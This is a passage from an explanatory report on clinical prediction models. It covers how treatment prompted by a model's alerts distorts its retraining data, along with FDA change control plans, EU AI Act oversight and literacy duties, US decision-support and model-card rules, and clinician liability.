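A further problem is that preventing an event the model predicted removes the evidence that the prediction was right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations.

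| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
| All patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Share of these whom the model flagged | 80% | 67% |

The model appears to have become less sensitive, and its alerts appear to be right only half as often, although the model hasn't changed. More effective treatment would make it look even worse. If treatment had prevented 90% of the deteriorations, the event rate among flagged patients would be 4% and the apparent sensitivity 29%.

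A model retrained on these records will estimate a 20% risk for patients like those it flagged before. That is a fair estimate for patients whom staff treat, but the hospital needs to know their risk without treatment. If the hospital sends alerts only above a 30% risk, the retrained model stops flagging these patients, and the 40 whom treatment would have saved deteriorate. The next records then show a 40% risk again, so another retraining could bring the alerts back.

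*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) recounts a well-known case in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were at low risk. The usual explanation is that hospitals gave these patients intensive care straight away, so fewer of them died. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent patients with asthma home.

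### The first simulations

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, noted that nobody had carefully studied how acting on a model's predictions affects its later performance. They examined how a false alarm can become self-fulfilling. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient then dies, so the records show the prediction as correct.

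Suppose a model predicts death for 50 patients, of whom 30 would die even with treatment and 20 would survive if treated. If doctors treat all 50, the model is right 60% of the time. If doctors trust the model and stop treatment, all 50 die and the model is right every time.

Adam and colleagues simulated how a model's errors can enter the data used to update it, using records from 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10% of whom had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician believed it, the researchers changed the patient's label to "died". They then updated the model and repeated the process. The model initially raised a false alarm for 20% of survivors, and that share grew with each update.

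The problem did not show up in the AUROC, a common measure of accuracy. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the event than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It stayed about the same because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, even as its threshold for predicting death kept moving. False alarms grew fastest when the model was updated on only the newest data, because older records from before its use partly protected against this. Clinicians who were sceptical of the model also slowed the growth considerably.

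*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) describes an error in the same direction as in the deterioration example. The researchers divided intensive care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death in one period and simulated its use in the next. They changed some of the deaths it had correctly predicted to survivals, as if treatment had worked, then retrained it.

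Even when this happened to only 5% of correctly predicted deaths, one retraining cut the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set for 90% sensitivity, specificity fell from 44% to 27%. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect from the deterioration example.

These are surprisingly large losses for so few prevented deaths. This may be partly because the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to be low-risk, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of the prediction. If about one patient in ten died, as in Adam and colleagues' data, the simulation would have added almost as many deaths as it prevented. The model might lose less accuracy in a hospital where staff don't neglect low-risk patients.

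The study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining. These losses are relative, so the fall from 44% to 27% is a 39% loss.

Using one model can also spoil a hospital's data for training another, even one that nobody has planned yet. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a tool that predicts acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. When using the tool prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, the simulation removed 185 of the 1,074 deaths from the records. A new model for predicting death, trained on those records, had a specificity of 54% instead of 63%.

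All of these results come from simulations in which the researchers set how often clinicians followed the model and how often treatment worked. They show that the problem can be serious, but not how large it is in any real hospital. The developers of SPARRA, a score in real use, were worried about the problem because general practitioners could already see version 3 and might act on it, which could affect the data for version 4.

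Later work focuses on patient outcomes rather than the model's accuracy. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said one such study proves that relying only on accurate predictions can sometimes make patients worse off. In the extreme example of the 50 patients above, the model became perfectly accurate because doctors stopped treating people they could have saved.

### When retraining helps

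Never updating a model is also risky. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of predicting which children would need a hospital bed. The model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024 without updates, but only to 0.838 with weekly retraining. Monthly retraining did about as well. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covered six years and found that retraining twice a year raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, with no further improvement from retraining four times a year.

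Both simulations ran the models on past records, so the predictions couldn't have influenced anyone's care. Predicting admissions may also be one of the safer uses of retraining, because preparing a hospital bed for a child doesn't make the child less ill, whereas treatment prompted by a model can prevent the event it predicted.

The problem also depends on the type of label. Treatment can prevent a patient from deteriorating, but it can't change whether a mole was a melanoma at the time of the photo. Image-reading models that learn from biopsy results therefore avoid this problem, though they still learn only from the moles that doctors chose to remove.

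### Keeping the data usable

A hospital can measure the effect of its alerts by withholding some at random. In the deterioration example, hiding a tenth of the alerts would leave 20 flagged patients without one. About eight would deteriorate, giving an estimate that matches the true rate of 40%. But with so few patients, the estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. About four of the eight would not have deteriorated if staff had seen the alert. Hiding 200 alerts would reduce the error to about 7 points but lead to about 40 preventable deteriorations, unless staff noticed the patients' condition some other way.

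Few hospitals could justify withholding an alert they know to be effective. Doing so is easier to defend when a tool is new and nobody knows whether it helps, as when Penda gave AI Consult to only half of its clinicians. Adam and colleagues thought clinicians would not accept randomised outputs, because two similar patients might get inconsistent predictions. A hospital could also restrict the randomisation to patients just above the alert threshold, who would lose least from a missed alert, but it would learn little about those at highest risk.

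Running a model in shadow mode before launch gives records that alerts haven't influenced, without taking a working alert away from anyone. However, it delays the launch, and the records go out of date as patients and treatments change. Shadow mode is less useful for a replacement model, because staff are still acting on the old model's alerts. SPARRA's developers faced this problem with version 4.

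Hospitals can also log which patients received treatment because of an alert. Medical Xpress (2023) quotes Vaid recommending that health systems track the people affected by predictions. This is hard because a doctor who orders antibiotics after an alert may have been about to order them anyway.

A log alone doesn't repair the data. Vaid and colleagues tried removing the logged patients from the training data and, separately, adding a variable that showed which patients staff had acted on. Neither fully restored the model's performance. When they built a new model for a linked outcome, the gain was barely noticeable at high rates of successful treatment. The deterioration example suggests why. If the hospital discards the records of all 200 flagged patients, it loses every example of the patients the model most has to recognise. If it keeps the records and marks the patients as treated, the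 data still don't show what happens to such patients without treatment.

Independent experts could instead read the notes and judge whether each treated patient had been about to deteriorate. They can recognise some clear cases, such as a patient whose blood pressure was already falling, but for the rest they have to guess what would have happened without treatment. They need to judge from information recorded before the treatment, or the patient's recovery will sway them. Expert review is much better suited to finding a missed fracture on an X-ray.

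Causal adjustment uses statistics to estimate what would have happened without treatment. If trials show that a treatment halves the risk, the 40 deteriorations recorded among flagged patients would have been 80 without it. If the treatment prevents only 30% of deteriorations, the actual number is about 57. Another method compares treated patients with similar patients whom staff left untreated. This requires enough untreated patients. Staff also usually have reasons for their choices that aren't in the records. If they treated the sickest patients, the untreated patients' outcomes will make the risk look too low.

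None of these methods is good enough to use alone. A cautious hospital would keep its records from before the launch, log treatments from the first day and randomise while it still doesn't know whether the alerts work, because these steps are hard or impossible to take later.

### Agreeing changes in advance

Clinicians' corrections usually can't change a commercial tool straight away, even when they are right. *AEGIS* notes that manufacturers generally lock AI devices after authorisation, so the model stays the same until they release a new version. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

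A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree on specific changes with FDA in advance, as part of the device's original authorisation or a later submission, and then make them without asking again. FDA explained in a webinar that the law allows such plans for all kinds of medical device, but the agency has written separate guidance for AI.

In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for three documents. The first lists the planned changes, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patients or accepting images from another scanner. The second describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the updated model must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally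 come from different sites.

For a sepsis alert, a plan might allow yearly retraining as long as sensitivity stays above 85% in every age group. If the retrained model's sensitivity is only 80% in older patients, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to turn the alert into a tool for another disease, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission, and the FDA can take legal action against a manufacturer that skips a required one.

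Fibresolve's second version is a documented example. Its plan allowed the company to add the extra patient data, but the new version had to meet the original performance targets and could not be worse than the first by more than the agreed margin.

The FDA is willing to consider plans for models that update themselves automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such a model can change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* warns that a model that keeps learning can suddenly lose what it learned before (catastrophic forgetting). An attacker who feeds such a model false data could also affect its answers for every later patient.

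FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. The guidance is final but consists of recommendations, so manufacturers may propose another approach. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the European Union's AI Act similarly doesn't require another assessment for changes that the provider defined during the first one, though it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

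So far, few manufacturers have used the American plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023, but the first final guidance came only in December 2024, so some manufacturers had little time to prepare one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 74% of the plans specified how the manufacturer would notify users of changes. Most of those relied on labelling or instructions for use, and only a third used a notice in the software, where a clinician would be most likely to see it.

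A plan also can't fix bad labels. FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they will determine the correct answer for each new case and whether they are using the best available method. A manufacturer that wants to retrain on hospital records would have to explain in its plan how it will handle hasty overrides, untested patients and events that its own alerts prevented.

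## Legal and professional duties of training, transparency and oversight

Most legal duties concerning training, transparency and oversight fall on developers and hospitals. Few apply directly to employed clinicians, although a patient may blame the clinician when something goes wrong.

| Rule | Who must act | What it requires | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Developers and hospitals | Support the AI literacy of staff | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
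| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals | Follow the instructions and assign competent overseers | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Developers that want an exemption from device rules | Let clinicians review the basis of recommendations | Current, but not binding |
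| US health-IT certification rule | Developers of certified record systems | Supply information about predictive tools | Repeal proposed in December 2025 |

### Training under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them. VDE, a German engineering association, quotes the definition of a deployer as a person or body using an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that uses an AI sepsis alert would therefore be a deployer, as would a doctor who buys an AI tool for her own practice.

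Article 4 of the AI Act covers providers and deployers of every kind of AI system. It used to require them to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any individual's level. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

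According to *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, organisations don't have to follow a set training format or obtain certificates. But the AI literacy duty covers contractors and the use of general chatbots, so it applies to a hospital whose doctors consult an LLM for their work. The regulator advises organisations to keep training records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

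A duty to train staff protects patients from wrong AI advice only if training makes clinicians better at recognising that advice as wrong. The Lahore trials did not test whether it does. The Act's definition of AI literacy covers the knowledge to use AI in an informed way and awareness of its risks, but it doesn't mention spotting an error in a particular case. A hospital might meet the duty with an introductory lecture like the one Hayden and colleagues gave their medical students, some of whom still did worse after consulting a chatbot.

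The weaker wording may therefore do patients little harm for now, since nobody has established what a "sufficient level" would be for a clinician. But it removes a reason to find out. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that organisations regularly check whether their training has met its objectives. A hospital could do this by testing staff before and after the course on cases with correct and wrong AI advice.

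### Oversight under the AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. The articles probably don't apply to a general chatbot that its developer doesn't sell as a medical device, even if doctors use it for diagnosis.

Article 14, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article separately requires that these people can disregard or override the output.

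Awareness of a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. The trained physicians in the second Lahore trial still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors. A provider could add a warning about automation bias to every screen without changing any of the clinicians' decisions. Hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded her own would limit its influence more, but some good advice might be lost. Article 14 lets the provider choose between these measures.

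Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements are close to the four conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set for meaningful oversight, but they omit time. "Support" could include enough time to check an output, but a hospital could also interpret it as access to an IT helpline.

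The Omnibus changed when both articles apply but not their wording. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the date for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament had proposed applying the high-risk requirements to these devices only through medical device law, but the final text keeps the devices under both that law and the AI Act.

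Part of that could still change. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. In those cases it can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. Those ranges include Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital could still have to assign a competent overseer to a tool whose developer no longer has to meet every part of Article 14.

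A company that lawfully sells a type and model before the high-risk rules apply can also go on selling identical copies without meeting those rules. For example, a hospital could buy an X-ray tool in 2029 that doesn't comply with Article 14, because the first copy went on sale in 2027. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. This limit protects patients from untested redesigns, but it also gives the company a reason to put off improving a display that radiologists find misleading.

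### FDA's condition that clinicians can check the advice

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excludes some decision support from the definition of a device. The software has to meet four criteria:

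1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

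An AI tool that reads mammograms remains a device because it fails the first criterion, no matter how well it explains its results. Software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values can qualify for the exemption.

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including on which patients. For each recommendation, the software should point out relevant gaps in the patient's data. For instance, if it suggests an antibiotic and the record contains no information about allergies, the doctor needs to know that. FDA asks developers to show the most important information first and make further detail available, and says some may need to run usability tests.

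Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment would therefore normally remain a device. In an FDA example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained how it distinguishes urgent decisions from others.

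The FDA reasons that urgency increases automation bias. The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* only partly supports this, but it was small. Even if urgency doesn't increase bias, a doctor in a hurry has less time to read an explanation.

A larger weakness is that the exemption depends on what the software enables clinicians to review, not on whether they review it. In several of the experiments on explanations, people who saw more information followed more of the AI's advice, including wrong advice. Software could satisfy the fourth criterion while its users accept nearly everything it recommends. This matters more for exempt software because FDA doesn't oversee it as a device, so the clinician is one of the main safeguards.

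Usability tests could include planted errors to check whether clinicians can independently review the software's advice. If clinicians had all the recommended information and still followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice, the developer would have little basis for claiming that they can. FDA doesn't ask for such a test, and its guidance is not binding, so developers can meet the criterion another way.

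### Information about predictive tools

A separate US rule covers the information that comes with predictive tools in electronic record systems. ONC (2024), the federal office that runs a voluntary certification programme for health software, issued the rule in January 2024. Developers that supply a predictive tool as part of certified software must disclose how the tool was developed, trained and validated. These rules, often called "model card" requirements, don't cover a chatbot that a doctor opens in her browser.

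The rule applies to certified software, which is very widely used. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, over 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians in office practice care for patients with its help. The government wanted clinical users to be able to judge for themselves whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe.

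In December 2025 the same office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed removing the model card requirements entirely. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), invited comments until 27 February 2026. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. A brief search found no final rule. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers not to remove their existing disclosures in anticipation of one.

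The office has a point about usefulness, since there is little evidence that clinicians consult model cards during their work. But hospitals can also use the cards when choosing tools. Without the rule, hospitals would have to request the information and might not get it.

Repeal would also make two federal agencies' policies inconsistent. FDA would still recommend that developers describe their data and test results if they want the exemption from device rules, while ASTP/ONC would no longer require similar information for certification.

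### Time to disagree

These rules help little if clinicians have no time to use the information or act on their doubts. AHRQ points out that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' mental workload, and that clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit.

Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to read a patient's file, and an AI summary cuts this to four. Over 20 patients, she saves two hours. If she also spends five minutes checking each summary against the file, she saves only 20 minutes. If the hospital has already filled the two hours with extra appointments, it has left her no time to check the summaries, even if it has trained her and given her full authority to reject them.

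Neither Article 26 nor the FDA's guidance sets a minimum time for review. A single minimum would make little sense for tasks as different as reading a scan and checking a prescription, but a hospital could measure how long a proper check takes before deciding how many patients to schedule.

### Blame for following and blame for overriding

Malpractice law differs between countries and between US states, but courts commonly ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. When a doctor disagrees with an AI tool, either following the tool or overriding it can look careless afterwards.

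An endocrinologist who overrides a tool's warning about a thyroid nodule risks blame if the warning was correct. If she suspects cancer but accepts the tool's incorrect classification of the nodule as harmless, the patient can argue that she should have trusted her own judgement. Any lawsuit would take place after the diagnosis was known, although she had to decide knowing only that her judgement conflicted with the tool's output.

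Hospital records can make overriding an AI tool's warning riskier for a clinician than following it. An override leaves a record of the warning and her written reason for rejecting it, while following the tool may leave no record of her doubts. She might therefore feel safer accepting a warning she believes is false, even if the law treated wrongly overriding and wrongly following the tool alike.

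The radiologist also has a reason to act on her own suspicion when the tool finds nothing, because a missed cancer is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than an unnecessary test. Her legally safest policy is to order a test whenever either she or the tool suspects disease. In the earlier screening example, with ten cancers among 1,000 women, this policy would find 9.6 cancers instead of 8, but it would also recall about 188 healthy women instead of 99. Fear of liability would make her rely too much on the AI's positive results and too little on its negative ones.

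A hospital can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance how clinicians should handle disagreements with an AI tool. If its policy sends disputed mammograms to a third reader, the first radiologist doesn't have to choose between her judgement and the tool's. The policy wouldn't bind a court, but she could show that she followed a procedure the hospital had considered beforehand, and the hospital would be answerable for it.

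### Whether oversight mainly shifts the blame

A common objection to formal oversight is that it protects developers and hospitals more than patients. The developer can say that it instructed users to check every output, and the hospital can say that it assigned a trained doctor to do so. Any remaining error then looks like the doctor's fault.

It can be unfair to blame a clinician for every wrong output she lets through, because even someone who is fairly good at examining, recognising and overriding wrong outputs will miss many of them. Blaming her would not make the errors easier to recognise, and it would give the developer less reason to improve the tool and the hospital less reason to allow more time for checking.

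Patients need a named person who can explain a decision, change it and answer for it. If no person made the decision, an injured patient may have to prove a fault in software that she cannot inspect. The Geneva workshop panel, which included patients, also gave high priority to being able to request human review.

This is a good argument for naming a decision-maker, but not for making her bear the cost of every error she misses. A patient could claim against the hospital, which could recover part of the money from the developer if the tool was at fault. The clinician would still have to explain her decision and answer for real carelessness. Article 26 fits this division fairly well, since it makes the hospital responsible for ensuring that the overseer has the competence, authority and support she needs.

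To divide responsibility fairly, a court would need to know more than whether a clinician clicked "accept". Hospital records should also show if the schedule gave a radiologist only 20 seconds per scan, or if the tool displayed its warning only after she had signed the report. A hospital that logs only overrides will have detailed evidence about clinicians' decisions but very little about its own decisions, such as how it scheduled their work.
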